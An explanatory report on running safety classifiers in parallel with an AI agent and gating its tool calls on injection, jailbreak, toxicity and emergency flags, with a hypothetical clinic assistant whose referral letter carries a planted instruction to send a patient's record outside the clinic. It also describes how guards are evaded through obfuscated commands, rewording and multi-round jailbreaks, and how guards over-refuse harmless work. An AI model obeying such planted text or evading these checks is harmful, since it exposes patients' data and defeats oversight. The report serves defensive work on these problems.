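# Safety classifiers that run in parallel and set flags before an AI agent acts

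## What the pattern is and where it came from

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, sees their results and continues until a task is done. The model acts through tool calls, which are requests for outside code to do something, such as send a message or change a record. Much of the text the model reads comes from strangers, and some of it is hostile, abusive or urgent in a way the model may handle badly. One safeguard is to run small classifiers in parallel with the main model. Each classifier scores the incoming text for one kind of risk and stores the result as a flag. Before any tool runs, ordinary program code checks the flags and either allows the model's chosen action or replaces it.

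Vendors and researchers call such classifiers guardrails, guard models or experts. In this report, "guard classifier" means any of these, including those that are just a list of rules.

### How one turn of an agent runs

A turn starts when a message arrives. The program adds it to the model's context, which is all the text the model has to work from: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and a description of each tool. The model then runs, a step called inference, and produces its output piece by piece. The output may be a reply to the user or a tool call, which is short structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. A tool call has no effect until the surrounding code parses it and runs the tool. The code then appends the result to the context, and the model runs again. This loop continues until the model produces a reply instead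 of another call.

*StepGuard* (2026), a paper on guard models for agents, uses notation that shows when a check should run. At step t the agent proposes an action aₜ, and it receives an observation oₜ only after the action is executed. The history Hₜ is the list of earlier pairs, from (a₁, o₁) to (aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁). To prevent harm, a guard must work from the user's request, the tool descriptions, Hₜ and aₜ. A guard that also needs oₜ can only diagnose what went wrong, because the action has already run.

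A hypothetical clinic has a telephone assistant that can book appointments, send patient records and transfer calls to staff. A caller swears at it, demands an appointment and mentions that his chest has been hurting for an hour. Software turns his speech into text. His request comes with a referral letter, whose text also goes into the model's context. Someone has added a line near the bottom of the letter instructing the assistant to send the patient's full record to an address outside the clinic. A careless model might book him a routine appointment for later in the week and send the record.

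### What the flags stand for

Prompt injection is text that tries to make a model follow instructions its operator or user did not give. It is direct when it is in the user's own message, such as a sentence meant to cancel the system prompt, and indirect when it comes in a web page, document or tool result. Greshake, Endres and colleagues named the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They planted instructions in pages that Bing's chatbot would read and showed that the text could steer the model even when the user could not see it. In applications with tools, the planted text could also control whether and how the model called other software.

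*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the typical case in terms of authority between three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working on it, and an outside source that the agent consults but that has no right to direct it. In the clinic, the caller is the user, the assistant is the agent, and the letter is the outside source.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its own rules, often by role-play or by disguising the request in some encoding. People disagree about how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in that software-security group's list of risks, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while the developer Willison (2024) has complained that people keep using one name for the other. Separate flags are useful in practice because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the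 victim in an indirect injection, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks. The man on the phone probably doesn't know what is in his letter, so hanging up on him would punish the wrong person.

Toxic language is abusive wording, from personal insults to hate speech. The designer decides whether it also includes swearing that isn't aimed at anyone.

"Emergency" is a looser term, and an operator has to define it for each deployment. A workable definition is a situation in which someone may come to serious harm unless a person acts soon. The flag describes a situation and doesn't imply that anyone has done wrong, so the agent should usually respond by giving more help, whereas the other flags tend to call for less.

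The clinic call should therefore set three flags in one turn: injection for the letter, toxic language for the swearing, and emergency for the chest pain. The jailbreak flag should stay unset.

### The pattern in five steps

1. The program copies the incoming text, attachment included, to every guard classifier.
2. It starts the main model at the same time, so that the checks add little waiting.
3. Each classifier writes its flag to the shared state, a structured record of the run that the agent's components read and write, apart from the text the model gets. A flag begins as pending and ends as clear, raised or error.
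4. When the model proposes a tool call, execution waits at a gate.
5. The controller, which is ordinary program code, reads the flags and decides. It can run the call, or it can override the model with a refusal, a fixed script or a transfer to a person.

In the clinic example, the model may well have written the call that sends the record before any flag is final. This does no harm, because a proposed call is only text until it is executed. At the gate, the controller finds three raised flags, discards the model's calls and transfers the man to a nurse.

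Running checks in parallel saves time, but it is safe only with the gate in step 4, which is easy to leave out. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a documentation page for its agent toolkit, describes input checks that by default start alongside the model and its tool calls, and warns that the model may already have run tools by the time a check triggers. With that setting alone, the clinic could send the record before the alarm is raised. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026), a paper about agents that observe, reason and act all at once, describes the same hazard, that a harmful action can go through before slower monitoring can intervene.

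The closest published system is *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Oracle. It assigns specialised classifiers to each kind of event in an agent's run, such as a user message, a proposed tool call or a tool result. The classifiers run in parallel and return verdicts in a common format, and a fixed ordering then selects the strictest response that applies. The team chose a fixed ordering partly to avoid putting another model in charge of the decision. MAS-Guard intercepts an input before the agent receives it, whereas in the five steps above the main model starts work before the checks finish. The three classifiers the team built look for direct injections, indirect injections and sensitive tool calls that the user's intent does not support, so they would not flag swearing or chest pain.

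The same pattern can serve purposes that have little to do with attackers. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) runs three checks in parallel before each tool execution, looking for faulty arguments, skipped tools, and calls that waste time or money. The system then lets the proposed call proceed, returns it to the agent with corrective feedback, or stops it and alerts a person.

The controller has to consider more than whether some text looks bad. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which also lets the model propose actions and a separate program decide on them, treats permission as depending on the state of the system: what has already happened, what the user has seen, and whether someone gave authorisation earlier. For example, sending a record to an outside address is routine if the patient signed a release last week. *StepGuard* points out that a context can contain a source of risk and still be safe if the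 agent recognises it and handles it properly. A raised injection flag means that the letter probably contains an injection, but it does not mean that the model obeyed it, and it is no reason to block the transfer to the nurse.

### Why not just write the rules into the prompt?

A cheaper alternative is for the clinic to add a few sentences to the system prompt telling the agent to transfer anyone who reports chest pain, never send records outside the clinic, and ignore instructions in attachments. Operators already write such sentences, and NIST lists the technique among its mitigations, along with wrapping the user's text in tags so that the model can distinguish it from the operator's.

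A language model receives instructions such as these rules through the same channel as data. NIST compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an old attack in which a database executes commands that someone typed into a form field. The clinic's rule and the letter's command end up in the same context, and the model has to work out which one has authority. In March 2025, NIST judged that current models remained highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection despite a growing number of defences. Newer models may resist better, but they still receive instructions and data through one channel, so better training only improves the odds that they tell the two apart.

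NIST also describes a different approach, which is to design the system on the assumption that the model can and will produce malicious output when it interacts with malicious people. Guard classifiers fit this approach only in part, because they also process hostile text and can be fooled. The controller fits it better because it receives flags and a proposed call, and if its rules are plain code, the letter's wording cannot change how it applies them. Prompt instructions are a poor last line of defence, but they are still worth including because they add almost no overhead and may help when every classifier misses.

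### From filtering replies to gating actions

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, already called putting a classifier next to a conversational model "classic". Their chatbot, built at Facebook, could only talk. They put one check on the user's message and another on the bot's reply. If either message looked unsafe, the program replaced the reply with a single noncommittal sentence or changed the subject to a topic drawn at random from 1,087 harmless ones.

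The team tested the layer on 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to goad chatbots into offensive answers, with three people judging each new reply. The bare model gave acceptable replies 55% of the time. Adding an earlier team's classifier raised that to 78.2%, and adding the team's own raised it to 87.2%. The best result, 94.4%, came from a classifier trained on about 5,000 similar adversarial conversations, which gave it some advantage on this test. All of the filtered versions changed the subject when the classifier fired, and people did not find the team's filtered bots significantly less engaging than the bare one. These results are for a 2.7-billion-parameter model from 2020 and can't be used to predict how current models would perform. The part of the work that lasted is the use of a separate classifier whose output can override the model's choice.

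Xu and colleagues' system would have served the clinic's caller badly. They put medical advice on a list of topics to avoid, along with politics, religion and drug use, and a message on any of those topics could trigger a canned response. They acknowledged that they had not worked on how to answer people who express an intention to harm themselves. That was a defensible choice for a chatbot meant for small talk, but sensitive messages are the ones that most need a real response from an assistant that answers a clinic's phone.

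The larger change came with tools. A chatbot could affect the world only through its reply, so checking the reply just before sending it was early enough. An agent replies after its tools have run. The reply "You're booked for Thursday at ten" would pass any toxicity filter, even if the agent had sent a record outside the organization several seconds earlier. Output checks in OpenAI's toolkit apply only to the final output, and OpenAI's developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, advises putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

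Logging, like a reply filter, comes too late to stop an action. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, give the example of an agent whose task is to summarise customer feedback. An injection in the feedback makes it produce a database command that reads out the user table and then deletes the audit log. Monitoring software would record this only after the attempt. They write that most current agent software executes tool calls with little or no checking. Their own program holds every call until it has scanned the arguments, then allows it, blocks it or leaves it pending for a person. It stopped all 48 attacks in a suite the team had built from known techniques, and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries containing an "or". These results show that a program can check calls before they run while blocking few harmless ones, but they give little evidence about attacks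 nobody has written a pattern for.

Moving a chatbot's filter in front of an agent's tools is also not enough. *AgentTrust* (2026) observes that classifiers such as Llama Guard, Meta's widely used content filter, judge a command to wipe a computer's disk by the text around it, when what matters is that nobody can undo the command. In tests reported in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of a curated set of violations while blocking 9% of harmless items. It caught only 54% of injections from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent retrieves, with a false alarm rate of 10%.

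## Detecting prompt injections and jailbreaks

One likely reason for Llama Guard's drop from 85% to 54% is that the second test set contained only sentences, with no indication of their source. Choosing a detector for injections or jailbreaks therefore partly means deciding what information to give it.

### From a score to a flag

A guard classifier converts a piece of text into a score, s, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text that looks more like an attack. The operator picks a threshold, θ, and the program raises the flag when s ≥ θ. *What Can Be Enforced?* defines the two resulting error rates as conditional probabilities:

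- False alarm rate: α(θ) = P(s ≥ θ | the item is harmless)
- Miss rate: β(θ) = P(s < θ | the item is harmful)

The detection rate is 1 − β, where β is the fraction of attacks the classifier misses. Lowering the flagging threshold θ catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Reducing both missed attacks and false flags requires a better classifier or better input.

Several kinds of program can produce the score. A fine-tuned encoder is a small language model that turns the input into a list of numbers rather than generating text. A final layer converts those numbers into scores for "injection" and "safe" that add up to 1. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model instructed to rate the text, for example with a whole number from 0 to 100. Pattern rules either match or don't, so they have no threshold to adjust. Llama Guard had none in those tests either, because it output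 only "safe" or "unsafe".

None of these scores is the probability that a message is an attack. A score of 0.95 from an encoder, for example, means that the message strongly resembles the attacks in the encoder's training data, but it doesn't account for how common attacks are where the encoder is deployed.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. On 132 instructions from AgentDojo, the 23 judges in *What Can Be Enforced?* had AUCs from 0.660 to 0.858, and bigger models did not reliably do better. AUC is a poor guide for setting up a gate because it doesn't show how many attacks a detector catches at the low false alarm rates a working agent needs. Three of the judges had AUCs of about 0.81 but differed visibly in how many attacks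 they caught at those rates.

One way to set the threshold is to choose an acceptable miss rate, δ, and score n known attacks. The threshold is the score at position ⌊(n + 1)δ⌋, counting from the lowest. With 100 attacks and δ = 5%, that is the fifth-lowest score. With 17 attacks and the same δ, the formula gives position 0, so there is no score to use, and the only way to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% is to block everything.

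With a target miss rate of 5%, all 23 judges blocked everything, because the test had only 35 attacks and used half of them at a time to set the threshold. With a 10% target, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the attacks but flagged 78% of the harmless instructions, because the threshold had to be set at the score of the lowest-scoring attack in each half. An operator who wants a low miss rate without flagging too many harmless instructions needs a large collection of relevant attacks, which a new deployment is unlikely to have.

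### Rules, encoders and language-model judges

Pattern rules take the least computation of any check. *AgentTrust* describes a program that searches each proposed action for 42 risk patterns and applies 170 rules to what it finds, typically within a few milliseconds. The rules examine the action itself, such as a shell command or a web address, and their main weakness is obfuscation. For example, someone can store the name of the delete command in a variable and then call the variable. This still deletes the files, but the command no longer contains the string that a simple rule looks for.

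The program rewrites commands in nine ways before matching them, and it was about 93% accurate on obfuscated commands. Its verdicts were correct in 96.7% of 630 scenarios, but the developer had already patched the rules before that test, so the figure doesn't measure how well they handle new cases. Injections written in ordinary prose are harder to detect because people can phrase the same instruction in countless ways.

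Encoders can recognise phrasings that nobody has written a rule for. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes an open-source agent system that runs an encoder and 37 pattern rules in parallel on each proposed action. The encoder is a version of DeBERTa, a small language model, trained on about 16,000 labelled texts covering 29 kinds of attack. The system blocks the action if a rule matches or the encoder gives an injection score of 0.85 or more. If the encoder detects an injection with a lower score and no rule matches, the system sends the action to a language-model judge.

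The encoder step took a median of 1.9 seconds, which is surprisingly slow for such a small model. Fokou attributes this to how the program loads the software that runs the encoder, and gives 10 to 50 milliseconds as typical for DeBERTa on an ordinary processor. The measured time reflects this implementation more than encoders in general, but it shows why it is useful to time the whole check and not only the model.

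The language-model judge in the same system, Claude Haiku 4.5, took a median of 2.1 seconds and at least 4.8 seconds in the slowest 1% of cases. By default it handles at most 100 calls a day. Judges like this one can follow a description of a risk without special training, but their results depend on how the prompt is worded. When *What Can Be Enforced?* compared three versions of the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's AUC on AgentDojo ranged from 0.499, which is no better than guessing, to 0.648. Two stronger models varied much less.

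An injection can also target the judge. Parallax puts a secret string in each request and blocks the action if the judge's answer doesn't repeat it exactly. This catches an injection that keeps the judge from repeating the string, but it would not catch one that changes only the verdict.

Guardrails seem to rank in the same order of speed outside office software. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guardrails on simulated household robots. Purely rule-based checks added almost no time, fine-tuned classifiers added a little, and guardrails that used large language models for their checks were the slowest. However, the rules were inadequate. AgentSpec, a rule-based system that checks each low-level action, did not intervene at all in 83% of the episodes in which the attacker had reworded a dangerous request in innocent terms.

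### What a jailbreak check needs to see

The evidence for a jailbreak is mostly in the user's own message, so that is the natural place to check. In the robot study, an attacker disguised 300 unsafe household instructions using five methods, and GPT-4o planned the robot's actions. The harmful outcome happened in 48% of episodes on average without a guardrail, and in 20% when Llama Guard 3 Vision checked the text of the instruction.

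The averages combine very different results for different kinds of attack. Llama Guard failed to intervene at any point in 15% of episodes that used RoboPAIR, a method in which a second model refines the prompt over ten rounds, and in 67% of episodes where the request described the dangerous act in harmless words. When Wang and colleagues had the same classifier read the robot's plan instead of the instruction, misses fell to 48% on the reworded requests but rose to 41% on RoboPAIR. A likely explanation is that rewording hides the danger in the request but not in the plan, while the plan no longer contains the manipulative phrasing that gives other jailbreaks away. A jailbreak flag from the message and a separate check on the proposed action would each catch some of the attacks that the other misses.

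More input can also make a classifier worse. When the team added the robot's camera image to the instruction, Llama Guard's average miss rate rose from 40% to 54%. They suggest that combining text with an image can weaken the signal that something is unsafe.

### What an injection check needs to see

A classifier may not be able to detect an indirect injection from its wording alone. "Send the patient's full record to this address" is a normal request when it comes from a patient changing doctors, but an attack when it comes from a stranger's letter.

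This helps explain Llama Guard's drop. It caught 85% on a set of 60 labelled tool calls written to cover particular policies, along with injection and destructive cases. The AgentDojo set consisted of 97 tasks that users might give an agent, counted as harmless, and 35 goals that attackers might plant, counted as harmful. Llama Guard received each task or goal as a bare instruction, without any surrounding conversation, web page or email. *What Can Be Enforced?* notes that several of the attackers' goals contain no hint of where they came from. The paper also points to Llama Guard's training on categories of harmful content, which carries over only partly to an agent's policies.

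The result is therefore a poor estimate of how often Llama Guard would catch a complete injection, with its surrounding text, in a live agent. It is also imprecise, because with only 35 attacks, a 95% confidence interval around 54% runs from about 38% to 70%.

A second experiment in the same paper tested whether a judge can use the source of an instruction. Each of its 123 pairs of cases had the same tool call and instruction text, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted tool output in the other. The experiment measured how often the judge gave the unauthorised case the higher score. A judge that ignored the source would score both cases the same and get 50%, because ties counted as half. A model with 0.5 billion parameters got exactly 50%, with every pair tied. One with 3 billion got 56%, and one with 7 billion got 97%. Labelling the source gives a detector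 the information it needs, but a small general-purpose model may fail to use it.

MAS-Guard, the Oracle system with specialised classifiers, accounts for this difference by giving each of its three experts a different selection from the agent's run.

| Expert | Input | What counts as a hit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompt injection | The latest user message | An attempt to override the agent's instructions, extract hidden ones or jailbreak it | Block |
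| Tool-result prompt injection | Recent tool results, with the latest user message as background | Content that works as a live instruction to the agent | Block |
| Sensitive unintended tool call | The conversation so far, the proposed calls and the tools' definitions | An action that the user did not request or has rejected, or that clearly doesn't fit the task | Ask the user to confirm |

The first expert covers both direct injections and jailbreaks. All three experts use the same model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and differ only in their prompts and inputs. This model is separate from the one running the agent. Kachuee and colleagues tuned the prompts on 2,200 samples from other datasets, aiming for the highest average of detection on harmful items and acceptance of harmless ones while keeping false alarms at or below 1%. The prompts include an instruction to allow unclear cases. The third expert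 doesn't run if the developer has marked every proposed tool as read-only.

In the clinic example, the first expert would receive what the caller said. It should not set its flag even though he is swearing, because it is prompted to judge the message by what he is trying to achieve rather than by his tone. The second would receive the referral letter together with his request for an appointment. The line about sending his record out of the clinic is unrelated to that request, so it is much easier to recognise as an injection. The third should find that nobody asked for the record to be sent anywhere.

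Classifiers can distinguish a prompt injection from a jailbreak only if the software labels third-party text, such as a letter the user received, as third-party content. If the software pasted the letter into the user's message, a classifier would attribute both to the user and might flag the user as the attacker.

The third expert also has a gap. It doesn't check whether a destination is authorised, and the designers left the current call's arguments out of the fields it receives. If the caller had asked the clinic to send his record to a specialist and the letter changed only the address, sending the record would still match his request. The second expert would have to catch the attack alone, or the controller would need a plain rule about addresses.

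Kachuee and colleagues tested the three experts without the rest of MAS-Guard, using an agent built on GPT-5.6-Terra. On Agent Security Bench, which includes direct and indirect injections, the share of successful attacks fell from 44.6% to 15.0%. On OverThink, it fell from 34.5% to zero. OverThink hides puzzles in retrieved documents to make a model waste effort on them. The user's question is harmless, so the reduction must have come from the tool-result expert. With LlamaFirewall, which combines an injection detector with other checks, the OverThink figure was 35.4%. The puzzles are recognizable as attacks because they are irrelevant to the user's question, not because their content is hostile.

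On ACIArena, a benchmark in which attacks spread between cooperating agents, the experts reduced the attack success rate only from 24.0% to 23.8%. In another benchmark, an attacker claiming to be a director of online learning turned a quiz task for one student into a request for every student's records. The experts missed the attack, but a separate policy on what each agent may do caught it. The team reports results for the whole agent and gives no false alarm or miss rate for each expert, so operators cannot use these tests to determine the error rate of any one flag.

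### False alarms on harmless text

Harmless text often looks like an attack. For example, a memo warning clinic staff about malicious letters might quote one verbatim. MAS-Guard's prompts instruct the model to separate live instructions from quotations and discussions of security, but an encoder can rely only on what it learned from its training examples to make that distinction.

Parallax's encoder scored 98.8% accuracy on held-out data of the kind it had trained on, but it caused many false alarms when Fokou tested the full system. Fokou fed the system 280 harmful tool calls and 50 legitimate ones directly, as if an attacker had already taken over the agent's model. With the encoder checking every type of action, the system blocked all 280 attacks and also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions, a false alarm rate of 36%. The encoder caused 14 of the false alarms, and the language-model judge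 caused the other four.

The encoder was trained to detect injections in text, but here it was classifying file contents, emails and web requests. All 14 of its wrong verdicts had a confidence of 1.00, so raising the threshold would not have removed them. The default configuration instead skips the encoder for seven action types, including writing files, deleting files and sending email. The pattern rules and then the judge still check those actions. With this change, the system blocked 277 of the 280 attacks and none of the 50 legitimate actions.

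Removing every false alarm for a 1.1% loss in coverage looks like a good trade, but the results should be read with caution. After early test runs exposed gaps in the rules, Fokou filled them before measuring the final results, so the attacks were no longer new to the system. Having no false alarms in 50 trials is also statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. The exemption may not explain all three misses, because one was a shell command that lists environment variables, and shell commands are not among the seven exempt types. The judge's verdicts vary from run to run, which could explain that miss and some of the false alarms.

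Newer detectors have similar trouble. Kachuee and colleagues also tested AgentDoG, a fine-tuned model that judges the agent's history of actions as well as the latest one. On OverThink questions with no attack present, the agent answered 81.3% correctly without a guard and 34.9% with AgentDoG. In one case, AgentDoG blocked a web search for the name of the Zodiac killer, and the agent gave no answer. A later version, AgentDoG-1.5, brought accuracy back to 78.6% but let 34.0% of the puzzle attacks succeed, almost as many as with no guard. A competing team ran these tests, so AgentDoG might do better in another setup, but they show that a detector can easily lower attack rates by blocking useful work.

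*What Can Be Enforced?* tested a judge with 3 billion parameters on a small agent that ran 949 AgentDojo episodes under attack. The judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 by blocking 78% of all proposed tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In the office-work part of the benchmark, completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%, even though no attack had succeeded there without the judge.

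### How the errors add up

A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low, and it was the limit that the MAS-Guard team set for tuning. What it means in practice depends on how rare attacks are. Let π be the share of messages that are attacks, d the detection rate and α the false alarm rate. The probability that a raised flag is real is then

P(attack | flag) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)α)

Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless messages. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are attacks and 99,900 are harmless, so the detector raises 90 correct flags and 999 false ones. Only about 8% of its flags are correct.

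Catching every attack would barely raise the share of flags that are real, because 100 out of 1,099 is still only 9%. Cutting false alarms helps far more. The false alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be real. The same detector would look excellent on a test set in which one item in ten was an attack, since 91% of its flags would be real. A pass is quite informative, because only 10 of the 98,911 messages that the detector passes are attacks, or about 1 in 9,900.

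False alarms also accumulate over a run, because an agent may read many documents before it finishes. If a detector checks 20 harmless tool results and wrongly flags each with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

False alarms would interrupt nearly one in five harmless runs. Lowering that share to 1% would require a false alarm rate of about 1 in 2,000 per result.

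This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but the results in one run often come from the same website or have the same format, so false alarms will tend to cluster. The average stays at 0.2 per run, but fewer runs have any, and some have several. The share of runs with a false alarm could range from 1%, if all 20 results in a run were always flagged or passed together, to 20%, if no run ever had more than one false alarm.

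Several classifiers watching the same text create a similar problem. If any one of three can stop the agent and each has a false alarm rate of 1%, then with independent errors the combined rate is

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

If three classifiers each wrongly flag 1% of harmless items, the share flagged by at least one ranges from 1%, when they all make mistakes on the same items, to 3%, when no two do. If any flag interrupts the agent and errors are independent, running all three on each of 20 tool results would interrupt about 45% of harmless runs.

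Correlation matters much more for misses. Suppose all three classifiers look for the same attack and each misses 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same case only 0.1% of the time. If they all miss the same cases, that rises to 10%, and the second and third classifiers add nothing. The clinic's injection, toxicity and emergency classifiers don't back each other up this way, since each looks for something different. Joining them with "or" lets more kinds of problems stop the agent, but an injection that gets past the injection classifier will usually get past the other two.

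There is some evidence that judges share blind spots. In a side experiment, *What Can Be Enforced?* took 34 attack instructions that a judge had originally flagged and tried 12 ways of rewriting each one. The most effective rewrite raised the miss rate by 45 percentage points for a judge with 32 billion parameters and by 64 for one with 70 billion. When either judge could block, the miss rate still rose by 41 points, so adding the larger judge to the smaller one helped very little. These numbers come from a small, selected sample and may not hold elsewhere. Still, an operator who plans to rely on several classifiers should measure how often they miss the same attack, because multiplying their separate miss rates could make the combination look far safer than it is.

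## Detecting toxic language and emergencies

Injection and jailbreak classifiers detect attempts to control the agent. Toxic language and emergencies usually involve no such attempt. The clinic's caller swears because he is in pain or has lost patience, and he mentions his chest because it hurts. He won't keep rewording his message to get past a filter. But he rang about an appointment and mentioned the chest pain in passing, so he may not know which of his words matter.

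### Where toxic text comes from

A toxicity flag should record whose words raised it, because the right response depends on that.

If the user is abusive, the agent can usually carry on with the task, perhaps after asking him to stay civil. People are often rude to machines and still need what they called about. The flag may matter more when the agent transfers the call to a nurse, who might like a warning.

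Toxic text can also arrive in retrieved material. For example, the agent might fetch a complaint that quotes a slur someone shouted in the clinic's waiting room. The clinic needs the complaint on file, so the agent should still process it. The flag should only stop the agent from repeating the slur to somebody else.

If the model itself writes something abusive, the system is at fault and the program should hold the text back. The check on the model's output can't begin until the model has written something, so its flag always arrives later than a flag on the incoming message. The check has to cover both the reply and text in tool calls, such as a message to a patient.

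### What toxicity classifiers label

Classifiers differ in what they count as toxic. Google's Perspective API, a service for scoring online comments, gives separate scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. OpenAI's moderation service has 13 categories, including harassment, hate, threatening forms of each, and three kinds of self-harm content. Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories, including hate and self-harm, but none for ordinary insults. If a caller told the assistant that it was a useless piece of junk, the remark would probably score high for insult on Perspective but pass Llama Guard.

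Profanity is a poor indicator of abuse. The message "My chest bloody hurts" contains a swear word but insults nobody, and the clinic needs to act on it urgently because it may describe an emergency.

The errors also affect some groups of people more than others. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The bias came from the training data, in which annotators had marked harmless phrases as offensive. Annotators did this less often when told which dialect a tweet was likely to be in. Those classifiers are old, so the factor of two may not hold for current ones, but newer models have a related problem. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024), language models rated text in 60 language varieties.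 Their ratings shifted with dialect, and they matched human ratings even less well than they matched each other across dialects.

A change of language can cause large errors in related tasks too. Külçe, Esen and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, tested how well several general-purpose models separated safe from dangerous health questions in Turkish. Llama 3.1 8B caught 94.3% of the dangerous questions but passed only 44.5% of the safe ones, so an operator using it as a filter would block more than half of all harmless questions. The test had no English version, so some of the errors may be due to the task and not the language.

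These results are a reason to measure false alarms separately for each dialect and language that callers use. They are also a reason to keep the response to a toxicity flag mild, such as asking the caller to stay civil. That request would annoy a caller who was flagged by mistake, but ending the call could keep someone from getting medical care.

### Three kinds of emergency

Acute medical danger, suicidal crisis and danger to other people show up in different evidence and need different help.

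The signs of acute medical danger are the symptoms, how they combine and how fast they are getting worse, and the caller needs an ambulance or a clinician. The signs of a suicidal crisis are what the person says about dying, a method or a plan, and the useful contact is a crisis line or someone trained to have that conversation. Danger to others may show up as a threat, or as a parent who has become too ill to look after a baby. In these cases the person at risk may not be on the line and the speaker may not want help, so the operator has to decide in advance whom to contact.

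A classifier trained on one kind of emergency can easily miss another. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) lists homicide risk, risk to dependents and self-neglect separately from suicide risk. The chatbots tested recommended immediate care in most emergencies. When a chatbot didn't, it had often identified severe deterioration but advised care within a day or two because the person had no active suicidal intent or wasn't currently violent. An operator with a single "emergency" flag should still test it on each kind of emergency separately.

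### ECHO

ECHO is an agent for people with chronic illnesses. It uses 17 tools to track medication, symptoms and appointments. Its guard screens each message before it reaches the main model, so the two run in sequence rather than in parallel, but the detection would work the same way in either design.

The first stage uses regular expressions, which match patterns in text, and takes less than a millisecond. One set detects jailbreaks and injections, another detects an explicit crisis, and a third detects requests unrelated to health. The crisis rule matches when a word for medication appears close to a word for self-harm. If it matches, the program shows the patient's emergency contacts and does not call the main model.

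Requiring both words avoids an alarm every time someone mentions tablets. The rule probably still flags "Can these tablets cause suicidal thoughts?", a sensible question about side effects, and it would miss "I've been saving up my tablets", which contains no self-harm word. Külçe and colleagues acknowledge that people can easily get around keyword rules by rephrasing, and they list adding more paraphrases to the crisis rule as future work.

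Messages that match no rule go to a learned classifier. It converts the message into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, then adjusts them using a graph of 2,029 labelled training messages. Links between similar messages of the same class pull the representation closer to that class. Links between classes that are easy to confuse push it away from the wrong one. The classifier then produces two outputs, a safe or unsafe verdict and one of nine intents:

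- benign general questions
- medication
- mild emotional stress
- chronic conditions
- non-acute injuries
- acute medical risk
- harmful treatment
- manipulation
- self-harm risk

The training penalises some errors more than others. Missed unsafe messages get a weight of 15 in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Self-harm risk gets a weight of 10 in the part of the loss used to learn intents.

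Each unsafe intent has its own response. For self-harm risk, the program shows emergency contacts with a supportive message, and for acute medical risk, it advises the patient to get emergency care immediately. If the patient asks about a harmful treatment, it recommends seeing a doctor. It answers manipulation with a generic refusal that doesn't reveal the reason. Safe messages go on to the main model with the intent attached. None of the nine intents covers danger to others, so a threat against a family member doesn't clearly fit any of them.

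Külçe and colleagues tested the classifier on 508 Turkish messages held out from training. It was 88.8% accurate, catching 90.6% of unsafe messages and passing 87.0% of safe ones. If the messages were evenly split, as these rates suggest, it missed about 24 of 254 unsafe messages and wrongly flagged about 33 of 254 safe ones. Real patients would send far more safe messages than unsafe ones, so most flags would be false.

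Pulling messages towards similar ones of the same class raised detection from 85.8% to 90.6%, which accounted for much of the gain over a plain classifier. The team's later additions together changed the verdict on about one safe message. Llama 3.3 70B, without training for the task, caught 85.6% of unsafe messages and passed 85.4% of safe ones, though it needs much more computation.

The 90.6% covers every kind of unsafe message, including attempts at manipulation. The test has no separate result for self-harm or for the crisis rule, so it doesn't show how many suicidal messages ECHO would miss. In the messages it did miss, the patient had phrased a serious problem as a routine question, much as the clinic's caller did.

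### Sending the patient to a person

ECHO responds to an emergency with fixed text, whereas Healink hands the case to a person. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Healink, an assistant for patients who have left hospital or a clinic. Healink's router runs first and sorts messages into four groups. Reports of life-threatening problems, such as chest pain, severe bleeding, anaphylaxis or suicidal thoughts, go straight to a clinician, and no model writes a reply. Empty, irrelevant or malicious messages end the session. Administrative requests go to non-clinical staff or software, and routine questions go to the rest of the system.

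The team hard-coded the clinical signs that trigger escalation so that the decision wouldn't depend on how a model reads the message. The program also escalates if a model call elsewhere in the system takes too long. This is a sound default for an emergency check because patients still reach a person when the system doesn't return a verdict.

Guan and colleagues evaluated Healink on 400 real follow-up questions, and 16 doctors compared its answers with those of human doctors on another 85. These tests scored the quality of answers, but the team reports no accuracy for the router, so there is no evidence of how often it catches an emergency. The clinic's caller would be a good test case because he mentions a life-threatening symptom within an administrative request.

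Polaris 4, a system for phone calls with patients, is closer to the parallel design. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a main conversation model surrounded by more than thirty supervisor models. Some supervisors check for overdoses, dangerous medication or worrying lab results, and others decide whether a call needs a human. Some guide the main model as it talks, while others run in the background and can pause the system before a sensitive action. The paper was written by Hippocratic AI, which develops Polaris.

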